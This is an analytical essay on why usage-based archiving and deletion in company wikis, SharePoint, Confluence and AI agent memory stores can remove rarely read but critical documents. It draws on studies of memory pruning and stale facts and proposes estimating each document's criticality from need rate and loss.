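They then checked whether required memories got higher estimates than the others. With random exposure, a randomly chosen required memory scored higher than a randomly chosen non-required one 66% of the time, compared with 54% when they randomised only the contents of the store and 50% for guessing. The two methods did about equally well on memories that the retriever returned at least 80% of the time (65.8% and 65.5%), so the gain from random exposure came from memories that the retriever rarely or never returned. Answer quality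 fell from 0.223 to 0.197 on a scale from 0 to 1 during the test, a difference that could easily be chance.

The main weakness is that Behnam and Wang built the pool knowing which memories were required. The three practical methods they tried for choosing a pool found almost none of those memories. Without a good pool, the test has to cover the whole store. When they spread the random places over a full store of 487 memories, 64% of the memories never received one.

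The number of searches needed is the number of trials per document times the number of documents in the pool, divided by the number of random places in each search. To give five trials to each of the 600 pages that match "orders system down", with two random places, Norbury would need 1,500 searches, which would take almost three years at ten a week. Nearly all of those searches would also happen while the database was working, so the trials would probably make the restore runbook look useless.

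Behnam and Wang ran into a related difficulty on LoCoMo. They estimated each memory's usefulness on half of the questions and compared it with its usefulness on the other half. No way of combining the estimates into a single score gave a correlation above about 0.1. Most required memories (77 of 109) mattered to only one question in about thirty, so averaging over questions hid their value. Scoring each memory by its best question instead meant keeping almost every memory. Behnam and Wang therefore present their method as a measurement and do not claim it can decide what to keep.

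### Stronger evidence for deletion than for keeping

They do work out how the evidence should affect the decision to delete a memory if a good estimate of its usefulness were available. Deleting a useful memory by mistake loses its benefit on all H future questions it would have helped with. Keeping a harmful one by mistake does harm only on the τ questions before the next review, when somebody can delete it. The ratio λ = H/τ measures how many times longer the effects of a mistaken deletion last than those of mistakenly keeping a memory.

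If the uncertainty about usefulness follows a normal distribution, the rule with the lowest expected loss is to delete only if

estimated usefulness < z*(λ) × standard error

The threshold z* is 0 when λ is 1, −0.90 when λ is 10, −1.72 when λ is 100, and −2.42 when λ is 1,000. Suppose Norbury reviews its documents every month, and a document would stay relevant for 100 months, or just over eight years. If searches arrive steadily, λ is 100, and Norbury should delete the document only if the estimate is at least 1.72 standard errors below zero. If nobody has ever seen a document, the standard error is infinite, so Norbury would never delete it under this rule.

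In a test with random exposure, the system deleted the lowest-scoring memories. Without this rule, it removed 300, of which 27 were required. With the rule, it removed 116, of which 6 were required. Much of the improvement came from deleting fewer memories, but the share of deleted memories that were required also fell, from 9% to 5%.

The thresholds don't carry over directly to a company's repository. This model penalizes keeping a memory only if the memory makes answers worse, so a document that is merely useless would stay forever. A company would also need to account for clutter and storage costs. The argument for caution still applies, because a search engine can later show a neglected document but not a permanently deleted one.

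### When access counts worked well

One of Behnam and Wang's results goes against the worry that removing little-used documents will delete needed ones. On the 30 LongMemEval questions, they used each of several rules to pick 30 memories to remove from every store. They then compared how often each rule picked required memories with how often random picking would have.

| Rule for choosing what to remove | Required memories picked, relative to chance |
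| --- | --- |
| Fewest accesses | 0.00 to 0.11 |
| Newest first | 0.34 to 0.86 |
| Lowest estimated utility, with random exposure | 0.68 |
| Lowest estimated utility, randomising only the store | 0.97 |

Removing the least-accessed memories was much safer than removing those with the lowest estimated utility, reportedly because required memories were accessed 1.9 times as often as typical ones. This difference held in 29 of the 30 cases.

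This is surprising, because more than half of the required memories were never returned for the question that needed them, and one would expect those to have low counts. The average could come from the 37 that the retriever returned more than 80% of the time. That would not explain why the rule also spared the others, and the paper offers no further explanation.

The result is still a fair reason not to dismiss access counts. Many of the company pages that nobody opens are probably old drafts and duplicates, and a rule based on views would remove a lot of those without harm.

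But LongMemEval can't show how such a rule affects a document that people rarely need. Each store comes with exactly one question, and a memory counts as required only if it is needed to answer that question. No memory can therefore matter once in ten years and be irrelevant the rest of the time. Behnam and Wang point out that a benchmark with one question per store cannot measure a memory's value for questions nobody has asked yet. LoCoMo comes a little closer, since most of its required memories matter to about one question in thirty, but the test of access counts did not use it. Even one in thirty is frequent compared with how often a company's daily searches concern a database failure.

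### When the occasion has not come yet

The restore runbook could rank first for every relevant query and still go unread for years, because the database rarely fails. The need rate determines how likely such a silence is. Suppose that occasions for a document arise at random and independently of each other, at an average rate of r per year. Divide a window of T years into n short intervals. The chance of an occasion in any one interval is about rT/n, so the chance of none in the whole window is (1 − rT/n)<sup>n</sup>. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

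P(no need in T) = exp(−rT)

For a runbook that staff need once in ten years, r is 0.1. A window of 180 days is 0.49 years, so the chance that nobody needs the runbook in that window is exp(−0.049), or about 95%.

| How often staff need the document | No need in 180 days | No need in 1 year | No need in 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Once a month | 0.3% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
| Once a year | 61% | 37% | 5% |
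| Once in ten years | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| Once in thirty years | 98% | 97% | 90% |

An inactivity window is the period without views or edits after which a tool treats a document as unused. It works well for documents that people need every month, because if nobody has opened one for 180 days, something has almost certainly changed. But if people need a document once every ten years on average, the company would have to wait about 30 years to have a 95% chance of seeing it needed even once.

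A short period without views is also very weak evidence that a document is useless. Suppose half of a set of old pages are useless, and the other half are pages that staff need once in ten years on average and always find. Before anyone checks the log, a given page has a 50% chance of being useful. That chance falls to 49% after 180 days without a view, 47.5% after a year, and 27% after ten years.

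Under these assumptions, how long a document has gone unused does not affect when it will next be needed. If Norbury has 200 documents that staff each need once in ten years on average, and people open them only when they need them, about 190 will have no views in a given 180 days. A tool that archives pages after 180 days without a view would archive those 190, and staff would need about 18 of them in the following year.

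In practice, the rate at which a document is needed can change over time. A database that has failed once may be more likely to fail again soon, and the need rate falls to zero when the company switches the old system off. Some needs are seasonal. If the finance team uses a procedure only in January each year, a tool that checks the previous 180 days on a random date will find no use about half the time.

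People also open documents that they don't need. Norbury's runbook had four views last year, even though the database didn't fail. If those views arrive at random, the chance of a 180-day period with none is only about 14%, so curiosity or a stray click may keep the runbook out of the archive for a while. Neither views nor a lack of them shows whether anyone will need the runbook.

### Why removing position bias does not help

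A click count corrected for position still measures frequency: how often people would click on a document if everyone looked at it.

Suppose Norbury shows the calendar and the runbook equally prominently in 100,000 searches, and everyone looks at both. If 20,000 people click on the calendar and 5 click on the runbook, these counts have no position bias and correctly show that people want the calendar 4,000 times as often. But they don't measure how much the company would lose if those five people could not find the runbook.

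Counting clicks separately for each query would help somewhat. Among people who search for "database restore", the runbook may well get more clicks than the calendar, and a ranker could learn this after enough searches. But an engineer dealing with a failure may paste in an error message that nobody at Norbury has searched for before, and the ranker would have no past clicks for that query to learn from.

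## How unread documents are retired, deleted or left to go out of date

When someone needs a document that nobody has been opening, the search engine may not show it, its contents may be wrong, or somebody may have deleted it. If Norbury's restore runbook has only dropped in the rankings, someone can move it back up in a minute once they notice. If a step is wrong, an engineer who knows the database has to correct it. If the runbook no longer exists, that engineer has to write it again, possibly while the database is down.

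Errors left in an unread page can also lead to its deletion. People can't correct a page they never find, and they are more willing to delete one that is full of errors.

### Fewer readers make fewer corrections

Documents go out of date because the things they describe change. Norbury last edited its runbook three years ago. Since then the company may have moved its backups to another server or given the password to a different team, and the runbook will still describe the old arrangement until someone updates it. When a page is busy, readers often notice details the author forgot to update.

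Suppose each view has a 1% chance of leading someone to notice a particular error and get it fixed. With v views a year, the average wait for a correction is

wait = 1 / (0.01 × v) years

An error lasts about four days in the calendar but about 25 years in the runbook, because the calendar gets 9,000 views a year and the runbook gets four. The runbook estimate may even be too low, since many mistakes in a restore procedure show up only when someone carries it out, and people who glance at it on an ordinary day don't.

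Outdated software documentation is convenient to study because a program can compare the documentation with the code. *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (2022) reports a search for documentation that still referred to parts of the code that no longer existed. At least one such reference appeared in 265 (27%) of 991 popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and in 101 (4%) of 2,277 Google projects.

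These figures probably understate the problem, since a page can name every part of the code correctly and still give the steps in the wrong order. The first group consisted of popular projects, so the figures also show that having many users doesn't keep documentation accurate. But the study didn't compare heavily read pages with neglected ones, so it can't confirm that pages with fewer readers have more errors.

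Developers also miss updates to pages that many people read. *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?* (2026) describes an AI tool that looks at a proposed code change and recommends edits to the project's README, the page visitors usually see first. The researchers ran it on past changes from 20 projects. For changes that developers had made without touching the README, 21.5% of the tool's recommendations matched updates that developers made later.

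This method counts only the omissions that somebody eventually noticed. The true share may be higher, because a maintainer of one project also found some recommendations useful where no update had followed. On a page with four views a year, an omission could easily go unnoticed for so long that this method would never count it.

### SharePoint's suggestions for retiring pages

Retiring a document means marking it as unmaintained and ranking it lower in search or removing it from the results, while keeping it stored. SharePoint has an AI feature that suggests pages to retire. Microsoft's *Improve your SharePoint site with Copilot in SharePoint* says the feature lists pages that nobody has viewed or edited for a period that users can adjust. Microsoft now calls this "demoting" a page. An earlier version of the guide, *Improve your SharePoint site with AI in SharePoint*, called it "retiring"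 and said the feature showed up to five suggestions at a time.

Demotion lowers a page in search results and in the results that AI agents use. The page keeps its address, so anyone with a bookmark or link can still open it, and it carries a banner stating that nobody currently maintains it. Microsoft's guide is inconsistent about how far the page falls. It describes demotion as an action that "deprioritizes" the page, but describes the Demote button as removing it "from search and agent visibility". The difference would matter little to an engineer who looks only at the first page of results.

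SharePoint demotes a page only after a person approves the suggestion. Anyone with permission to edit the page can do this, even if they don't own it or understand what it is for. They can open the page before deciding, and can also dismiss or postpone the suggestion. To undo a demotion, someone opens the list of demoted pages, selects the page and unchecks a property called IsDemoted. SharePoint then treats the page as modified and stops suggesting it for demotion. If nobody views or edits the page after that, SharePoint will presumably suggest demoting it again once the inactivity window has passed.

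This design is cautious, since it deletes nothing and a single checkbox reverses it. But people can only reinstate a page if they know it exists. An engineer who searches for a runbook and doesn't find it may conclude that nobody wrote one.

Repeated reviews also make it likely that a rarely read page will eventually be listed. Jon Norris, who is responsible for Microsoft's internal technical support site, uses the tool every six months to find pages that need retiring or refreshing. Suppose Norbury does the same with a window of 180 days, and nobody edits the runbook or the breach procedure. If their views occur at random, the runbook has a 14% chance of being listed at any one review, and the breach procedure 5%. Over ten years, the runbook has a 95% chance of being listed at least once, and the breach procedure 66%. Each time a page is listed, it stays in search only if the reviewer recognises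 its importance.

### Confluence's inactivity rules

Confluence is a company wiki made by Atlassian. *Manage your stale pages... in bulk!* (Hooper, 2024) announced a filter for pages that had no views, comments or updates in the last 180 days. Administrators can change the period, then archive or delete the listed pages in bulk. To help them decide, Confluence also shows each page's owner, how long ago someone last viewed it and how many views it had in the past year.

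Atlassian's *Clean up a space with the content manager* gives the current limits. The filter offers periods from over 7 days to over 6 months. An administrator can delete up to 100 items at a time or archive up to 500, and someone who archives 500 pages at once has probably not read them all. Deleted items go to the trash, where an administrator can purge them permanently.

The filter skips any page that has other pages nested under it, because moving such pages could accidentally change who can see their contents. A runbook with nothing nested under it gets no such protection. An administrator can also archive a parent page along with its nested pages, but cannot choose which ones to include. Archiving the main page of a finished project this way could therefore remove a procedure that staff still rely on.

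Companies can also automate the process with rules that act on every page nobody has viewed for a chosen period, which Avinoam (2024) announced in *Now Available*. A rule can archive the page or send an email about it. An email gives the owner of a neglected runbook a chance to check it, whereas automatic archiving removes the runbook without anyone having looked, unless the company has set up an exception such as a "no-archive" label.

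According to Atlassian's *Archive content items*, an archived page disappears from the wiki's content tree and from quick search, but existing links to it still work and have an "Archived" label beside them. Users can include archived pages in an advanced search, but they have to select that option each time, which prompted a feature request, Atlassian's *Allow “Show archived content” to be enabled by default*. Atlassian's AI assistant, Rovo, may also leave archived pages out of its answers by default. Two people said so in a forum thread started by Dmitriev (2025), although neither was an Atlassian employee.

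Archiving also turns off editing and commenting to preserve the page as it was. To correct a mistake, a reader must first restore the page, which only its creator or someone with archiving permission can do. Confluence emails the creator when another person archives a page, which is a useful safeguard if the creator still works there. Norbury's design record is seven years old, so its creator may well have left.

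Staff can also use a list of inactive pages to find pages that need repair. One user who replied to Hooper's announcement had opened a neglected part of his company's wiki and found "exactly which content needed revision". A company with a rarely used runbook would benefit much more from the filter if its staff used it to find pages to repair.

### Retirement lowers future views

People are less likely to find a retired page when they need it, so retiring a page tends to cause the low traffic that seems to justify retiring it.

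Suppose staff need a page once a year on average. While the page is in search, 80% of those who need it find it. After it is retired, only 10% do, through old links. The chance that the page gets no views in a year rises from 45% (exp(−0.8)) to 90% (exp(−0.1)).

If Norbury deleted any retired page that got no views for a further year, it would delete 90% of these needed pages. The extra year provides almost no information about whether a page is useful. If the company thought there was a 50% chance that a page was useful, a year without views after retirement should lower that only to 47.5%. If the page had stayed in search, a year without views would have lowered it to 31%.

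Failed searches might reveal the mistake, because the SharePoint feature that suggests pages for demotion also lists terms that people searched for without finding relevant results. If engineers searched for a retired runbook, an administrator might see their queries in the list and reinstate the runbook. But the tool recommends writing new content, so Norbury could end up with a hurried new runbook while the original remained hidden. And if nobody searches for the runbook until the database fails, the list will show the problem too late.

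### AI agents that delete unused records

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, often in several steps. Many store records of earlier tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples when given a new task. The store keeps growing and much of it is never useful again, so the designers of these agents face the same problem as the owner of a wiki.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested a deletion rule based on use with three agents:

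- EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about patients' health records. It did 2,392 tasks and retrieved four records for each.
- AgentDriver predicts the path a self-driving car should take over the next three seconds. It did 2,000 tasks and retrieved one record for each.
- The CIC-IoT agent identifies types of attack in network traffic. It did 1,200 tasks and retrieved three records for each.

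The rule compares a record's total number of retrievals at two moments, t′ and t, and deletes it if

retrievals up to t − retrievals up to t′ ≤ α

EHRAgent checked its records every 200 tasks with α set to 0, so it deleted any record it hadn't retrieved in that period. The other agents used a period of 300 tasks and an α of 1, so they also deleted records they had retrieved only once.

Before storing a new record, the system checked whether the agent had done the task well. In the loose version, a language model made this judgment. In the strict version, the researchers compared the result with the known correct answer.

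| Agent | Check | Records, without and with deletion | Success rate, without and with deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EHRAgent | Loose | 1,881 and 379 | 31.35% and 30.30% |
| EHRAgent | Strict | 1,012 and 302 | 38.89% and 39.04% |
| AgentDriver | Loose | 1,161 and 426 | 37.04% and 36.39% |
| AgentDriver | Strict | 1,178 and 467 | 50.94% and 50.94% |
| CIC-IoT | Loose | 1,083 and 163 | 60.67% and 59.58% |
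| CIC-IoT | Strict | 860 and 148 | 63.33% and 61.83% |

The stores shrank by 60% to 85%, and no agent's success rate fell by more than 1.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that most unused records in these stores were redundant. Deleting unused records seems reasonable if every task matters equally.

Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records that had led to poor results. The rule applied only to records the agent had retrieved about five times, so it never removed one for lack of use. With the strict check, the rule raised the success rates of all three agents, to 42.65%, 51.81% and 67.67%, though it deleted far fewer records. With the loose check, it lowered the CIC-IoT agent's success rate to 53.08%. Judging records by their results can therefore work better than counting retrievals, but only if the check is reliable.

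### What average accuracy can hide

EHRAgent's loss of 1.05 points is about 25 of 2,392 tasks. This is a net figure, so the agent could have failed at 100 tasks it used to get right and succeeded at 75 it used to fail. The average doesn't show which tasks changed. If a record mattered to just one task, losing it would lower the success rate by 0.04 points, however serious that task was.

Suppose an assistant at Norbury answers 10,000 questions a year. A routine wrong answer costs £5 of someone's time. One question is about restoring the orders database, and a wrong answer to it costs £500,000. A clean-up of the assistant's store removes the runbook for that restore, so the assistant gets the question wrong, but the clean-up also helps it get 50 more routine questions right. Its accuracy rises by 0.49 percentage points, and Norbury is £499,750 worse off.

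The rule is likely to delete such records. If an agent retrieves a record for one task in 1,000 on average, there is an 82% chance that it won't retrieve the record in any given 200 tasks. EHRAgent's settings would then delete the record.

Xiong and colleagues tested what happens when the work changes. They sorted the tasks for two of the agents into three groups and had each agent do one group after another. A version that combined both deletion rules held up well. However, no group came back after the agent had finished it. The test therefore didn't show whether deleting a group's records would hurt an agent when those tasks returned after a long gap, as database failures do at a company.

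### Newer forgetting rules

When space runs out, a common rule called LRU (least recently used) deletes whatever has gone unused longest. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, warns that LRU and similar rules may remove knowledge that agents seldom access but need for correct decisions. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) reports that designers still commonly use simple rules, such as letting a record's score decay with time or deleting records below an importance threshold, alongside methods that learn what to delete.

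Copilot Memory, a feature of GitHub's coding assistant that stores facts about a software project, deletes facts that go unused. When GitHub (2026) launched the preview, it announced that memories would expire after 28 days. According to its current documentation, they are deleted after 28 days without use, and the timer may restart when Copilot checks a fact against the code and uses it. A fact that developers need only for a yearly task would usually be gone before they needed it again. Copilot can often relearn such a fact from the code, which limits the consequences, but an employee's undocumented reasons for a decision seven years ago would be much harder to recover.

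Several other systems use a forgetting curve, borrowed from research on human memory:

R = exp(−t / S)

R is a record's retention score, t is the elapsed time and S is the record's strength. In *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026), t is the number of days since the record was last used, and S starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each use. The system deletes a record when R falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, it would delete an unused record after three days, and a record used ten times 33 days after its last use. The tests of this system didn't simulate the passage of time, so they provide no evidence about whether the rule deletes the right records.

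*SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) includes an importance score in a record's strength, S, along with how often the record has been confirmed and how emotionally significant it is. As R falls, a record moves from active to warm, cold, archive and finally forgotten. Importance delays this for an unused record but doesn't prevent it, because R reaches 0.05, the level for "forgotten", when t is about three times S, whatever S is.

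The rule in Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026), in *Selective Forgetting*, can keep an unused record indefinitely. Their system stores people, events and other items as points in a network, and scores each one like this:

score = 0.35 × recency + 0.25 × frequency + 0.20 × centrality + 0.20 × newness

The system deletes items that score below 0.10. Part of the score is centrality, which depends on how many links an item has. If each part runs from 0 to 1, an item with a centrality above 0.5 stays even after all its other scores have fallen to zero. This protects well-connected items, but the system would still delete a runbook that nothing links to.

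In their test, the rule removed 9.8% of 27,021 items. Accuracy, as judged by a language model, fell from 30.0% to 28.4%. That is a difference of eight questions out of 500, which could be due to chance. As with the three agents above, this average doesn't show whether those questions were important.

*Novel Memory Forgetting Techniques for Autonomous AI Agents* (Fofadiya and Tiwari, 2026) describes a system that scores records on recency, frequency and similarity to the current query. When the store exceeds its limit, the system keeps the records with the highest total score. Including similarity helps with the current task, but it counts against a restore runbook if the deletion happens during a conversation about an unrelated topic such as holidays.

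Another approach is to predict which records will be valuable. *Learning What Not to Forget* (2026) trains a small scoring program to identify the parts of an agent's history that are critical to its tasks, and keeps them word for word. Like a company deciding what to archive, the program works without access to the future question. It could, in principle, keep a record that nobody has used. How well it would keep the records needed in a rare emergency depends on whether its training included anything similar.

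*Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (2026) reports that recall of dormant safety-critical facts after memory compression fell from 0.83–0.87 to 0.00–0.01 when the compression method couldn't see the question that would be asked later.

### The case for pruning

Keeping every document also does harm. Atlassian argues that archiving makes current work easier to find and reassures people that what remains is accurate. Microsoft describes retiring inactive pages as a way to keep an intranet fresh and relevant. Neither company gives supporting measurements where it makes these claims, but experiments with AI agents suggest that bad records can do considerable damage.

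When Xiong and colleagues let EHRAgent store every result, including its mistakes, it succeeded at 13.04% of tasks. It succeeded at 16.89% with only its 100 original records, and at 38.86% with the strict check on new records. The agent tended to copy whatever it retrieved, so it could repeat a stored error in a later task and then store the new wrong answer too.

For *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) put old and new versions of 892 facts into a store. The facts had changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team the cyclist Peter Sagan rode for. When asked for the current value of the 468 facts used for testing, a search engine that matched by meaning put an outdated version first 53% of the time. Both versions of the Sagan fact mention him and a team, so matching by meaning gave no basis for ranking the newer one higher.

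Putting the current version of a fact first didn't solve the problem. Murshed compared two stores whose top results matched on every question. One also returned old versions of the fact lower down, while the other had removed them. A language model read the top five results and answered.

| Language model | Old versions present | Old versions removed | Old versions present, with years shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
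| qwen2.5:14b | 32.7% correct | 98.3% correct | 98.3% correct |
| glm-4.6 | 68.4% correct | 97.9% correct | 95.7% correct |

Removing the old versions clearly helped, but showing the year beside each statement worked nearly as well without deleting anything. This second method depends on reliable dates. In a company, the date of the last edit can mislead, because somebody may have corrected a typo in an obsolete policy yesterday, while a runbook from three years ago may still be right.

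Marking a record as outdated can also work, if the search engine takes the mark into account. Graphiti, a memory system that Murshed tested on 150 facts, marked most of the old versions as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks. Answers based on the search results were correct 59.3% of the time, and 89.3% after Murshed changed the search to put the valid versions first.

These results support removing or marking documents that a newer version has replaced, but not removing documents because few people read them. Facts in StaleBench were outdated because newer values existed, regardless of how often anyone reads them. At Norbury, the most-read copy of the expenses policy might be the obsolete one, because everyone has bookmarked it, while the restore runbook has few readers and no replacement.

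Another reason to prune is that removing useless pages can make a critical but rarely read document easier to find. Suppose 400 of the 600 pages that match "orders system down" are useless, and Norbury removes them. If they were spread evenly through the results, the runbook would rise from 60th place to about 21st and, on the AltaVista curve, get about five times as many clicks.

Pruning by usage would help the runbook less. If the search engine already ranks by usage, the pages above the runbook tend to be more popular, so removing the least-read pages would mostly clear out results below it and might remove the runbook too. Pruning would help more in a search engine that ignores usage, where unread pages can appear anywhere in the list.

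Deciding which documents are obsolete is also difficult, even for a language model that reads them. Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a published method in which a model looks at the stored facts closest to each new one and decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete them. Answers based on the store were correct 98.0% of the time when glm-4.6 made the decisions, and 86.7% of the time with the smaller qwen2.5:14b. With the smaller model, no version of 13.3% of the facts appeared anywhere in the results. It had deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement didn't mention. The test covered only 150 facts, but it shows how an AI system that tidies a repository could delete documents that were neither outdated nor duplicates.

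Murshed also warns against overwriting old records when people need the history itself, as in audits and compliance. Norbury's design record describes a billing system as it was seven years ago. A newer description could not replace it, because the record explains why the company made its original choices.

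## Criticality: the loss if a document is missing or wrong

A document's criticality is the expected loss if it is missing, unfindable or wrong when somebody needs it. Norbury can't learn from click counts how much it would lose if the holiday calendar or the restore runbook vanished. A company can make a rough estimate of criticality without any record of views.

### The formula

As a yearly figure,

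criticality = r × L × (1 − s)

Here r is the need rate, in occasions per year. L is the extra loss on each occasion if that person has no correct copy and no substitute for it, and s is the share of that loss that a substitute would prevent. A substitute might be a colleague who remembers the steps, a supplier's manual or a copy in another system.

L is the loss when a document is missing or wrong, minus the loss that would occur even with a correct document. When the orders database fails, Norbury loses money even if the engineer has a perfect runbook. If the outage lasts three hours with the runbook and nine hours without it, only the six extra hours count toward L.

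A substitute reduces the loss only if it is available when the document is needed. A copy of the runbook on the server that has just failed is no substitute. The value of s can also change while the document stays the same. If one engineer knows the restore procedure by heart and Norbury can reach her in half of all emergencies, the runbook's criticality is half what it would be without her, so it doubles if she resigns.

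A missing document and a wrong one can cause different losses, so a company should estimate them separately. An engineer who can't find a runbook knows to look for help. One who finds an incorrect runbook may follow it even if a good substitute exists, and the damage may be greater.

The formula also gives the cost of poor search results. If someone who needs a document finds it with probability p, the expected yearly loss from failed searches is criticality × (1 − p). For a document with a criticality of $60,000 a year, a fall in p from 0.9 to 0.3 would cost the company an extra $36,000 a year on average.

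### How criticality differs from similar properties

People often call a document "important" when they mean one of several other things.

| Property | Meaning | How it can differ from criticality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | How well a document matches a query | The lunch menu is a perfect match for "lunch menu", but its loss would cost little |
| Popularity | How often people open it | Staff open the calendar daily and the restore runbook almost never |
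| Authority | Whether it has the standing to settle a question | The board approved the dress code, while the only notes on an old payment system may be one engineer's |
| Accuracy | Whether its contents are correct | A runbook with a wrong step is still critical, and the error makes a loss more likely |
| Confidentiality | How much harm would follow if the wrong person read it | The evacuation plan is on every wall, yet people may depend on it in a fire |

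Confidentiality is probably the easiest to confuse with criticality, because companies often label both in the same scheme. *Using Business Impact Analysis to Inform Risk Prioritization and Response* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, defines an asset as critical if it supports an essential mission, and as sensitive if it holds information that unauthorised people must not read or change. This differs slightly from the definition above, because it counts tampering under sensitivity. The definition above counts it under criticality, since an error affects someone following a runbook in the same way whether an intruder or a careless colleague introduced it.

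### A calendar and a runbook in dollars

Suppose staff at a company like Norbury open a holiday calendar 10,000 times a year, and each view saves a dollar's worth of time. The calendar is worth

10,000 × $1 = $10,000 a year

The company also has a restore runbook that staff need once in ten years. When they do, it shortens the outage by six hours, and each hour of outage costs $100,000. Its value is

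0.1 × 6 × $100,000 = $60,000 a year

So the runbook is worth six times as much as the calendar, even though staff need the calendar 100,000 times as often.

The calendar saves about $10,000 every year, while the runbook saves nothing in about 90% of years and $600,000 in a year with one failure. The yearly averages don't reflect this difference, so a company that couldn't survive a sudden loss of $600,000 should care more about the runbook than its average suggests.

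The company would also lose less than the calendar's $10,000 if the calendar were deleted. About 27 people open it each day, so someone would complain by lunchtime. If a new one were posted within two days, the company would lose about $55 of staff time, plus the work of writing the replacement. Nobody would notice that the runbook was missing until the database failed. Heavy use therefore gives a document some protection against accidental deletion that rarely used documents lack.

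This comparison depends on the estimate of the runbook's value, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If an hour of outage costs $10,000, the runbook is worth $6,000 a year and the order reverses. An overestimate of a little more than sixfold is enough to reverse it. Smaller errors can also combine to produce a large one. If the need rate, the hours saved and the cost per hour are each 2.2 times too high, their product is more than ten times too high.

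### Why coarse bands may be safer

A list sorted by yearly value looks precise, but small changes in the guesses would reshuffle much of it. One alternative is to sort documents into a few broad bands by how much the company would lose on a single occasion. Suppose a company uses these:

- Low: under $1,000
- Moderate: $1,000 to $50,000
- High: over $50,000

The calendar is in the low band, with a loss of $1 per occasion, and the runbook is in the high band, with a loss of $600,000. If the runbook estimate is ten times too high, the true loss is $60,000, which is still in the high band, even though the same mistake reversed the ranking.

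Bands don't help much with a document near a boundary, since a 10% error in an estimate of $55,000 could change the band. Bands also put losses of $60,000 and $60 million together, and those based on a single occasion don't account for how often the occasion arises. A company could also group need rates into a few broad bands, such as yearly, once a decade, or less often.

Quinn and colleagues describe a common scale with three levels of harm (limited, serious and severe). They argue that consistency usually matters more than exact figures, because staff can still use rough estimates to tell which losses are worse, and can improve the estimates in later rounds. This advice is sensible, though they support it with reasoning and not with test results. NIST (2010) uses the same approach in its contingency-planning materials, which include separate templates for low-, moderate- and high-impact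 systems.

### How much a runbook shortens an outage

The six hours in the example are based on a well-known figure from Google's *Introduction*, the first chapter of its book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large computer systems running). The chapter claims that writing down good practice in advance in a "playbook", another name for a runbook, improves the average repair time roughly threefold compared with "winging it". If a repair takes three hours with a runbook and nine without, the runbook saves six hours.

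The chapter supports the threefold figure only with the words "we have found". It doesn't report how many incidents Google compared, how it measured them or whether they were similar. The claim may well reflect long experience, but nobody outside the company can check it.

Some of the benefit may also come from the thinking rather than the document, because Google compares improvising with thinking the problem through and then recording the answer. According to the chapter, a *practised* engineer with a playbook also does much better than a jack-of-all-trades without one. An engineer who opens Norbury's runbook for the first time during a failure has neither practised with it nor helped write it.

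Suppose the repair always takes three hours with the runbook, and only the time without it varies.

| Repair time without the runbook | Improvement | Hours saved | Value of the runbook per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 hours | 3 times | 6 | $60,000 |
| 6 hours | 2 times | 3 | $30,000 |
| 4.5 hours | 1.5 times | 1.5 | $15,000 |
| 3.3 hours | 1.1 times | 0.3 | $3,000 |

The runbook is worth more than the calendar if it shortens the outage by more than an hour. So Google's figure could be much too optimistic without changing which document ranks higher, provided the need rate and the hourly cost are about right.

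### A breach notice due in 72 hours

Norbury's data-breach notification procedure had six views last year, but it might matter because of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in its own version after leaving the EU. An organisation that becomes aware of a personal data breach must notify the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The notice must describe what happened, the likely consequences and the organisation's response, with rough numbers of the people and records involved where possible. If the risk to those people is high, the organisation must also tell them.

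If staff discover a breach at six on a Friday evening, they have until six on Monday evening to work out whose records leaked, write the notice and get a director to approve it. The breach procedure loses much of its value after that deadline, whereas a runbook that turns up late in an outage can still prevent further losses, because those build up hour by hour.

To put a number on it, suppose Norbury has a reportable breach once in five years. With the procedure it has a 5% chance of missing the deadline, and without it a 30% chance. Missing the deadline costs £100,000 on average, mostly in lawyers' fees and management time. The procedure is then worth

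0.2 × (0.30 − 0.05) × £100,000 = £5,000 a year

The regulator's website explains the general rules, so it is a good substitute for part of the procedure. But it doesn't list which Norbury director signs the notice, or who can identify the affected customers at a weekend. If the website's guidance would prevent half the loss, the procedure's criticality falls to £2,500 a year.

The maximum fine would be a bad estimate of the loss. Under the British rules it is £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Using £8.7 million in place of £100,000 would raise the first result to £435,000 a year. But the law allows an organisation to supply information in stages and to give reasons for a late notice, so a short delay need not lead to any fine. Norbury would do better to look at how regulators have treated companies of its size.

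### Fogbank and the loss of institutional history

Old records can be critical even when an organisation has no immediate plan to use them. Fogbank, a secret material in some American nuclear warheads, is a well-documented example. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to extend the life of the W76, a warhead carried on submarines, which required making Fogbank again.

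GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the difficulty. NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, and NNSA had dismantled the production plant, apart from a small pilot plant. The new plant's final batches turned out to have problems in March 2007. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was a year late, and the problems cost $69 million:

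- $22 million to fix Fogbank production
- $23 million to develop an alternative material
- $24 million to keep the plant that would assemble the warheads ready while it waited

Missing records account for only part of the $69 million. GAO put most of the blame on management. NNSA knew from the start that Fogbank was one of the highest risks and had a plan to manage it, but didn't carry out the plan properly. It opened the new plant about a year late, did less work in the pilot plant than it had intended, and put off developing an alternative material until 2007. The delay in opening the plant was almost exactly as long as the whole programme's delay.

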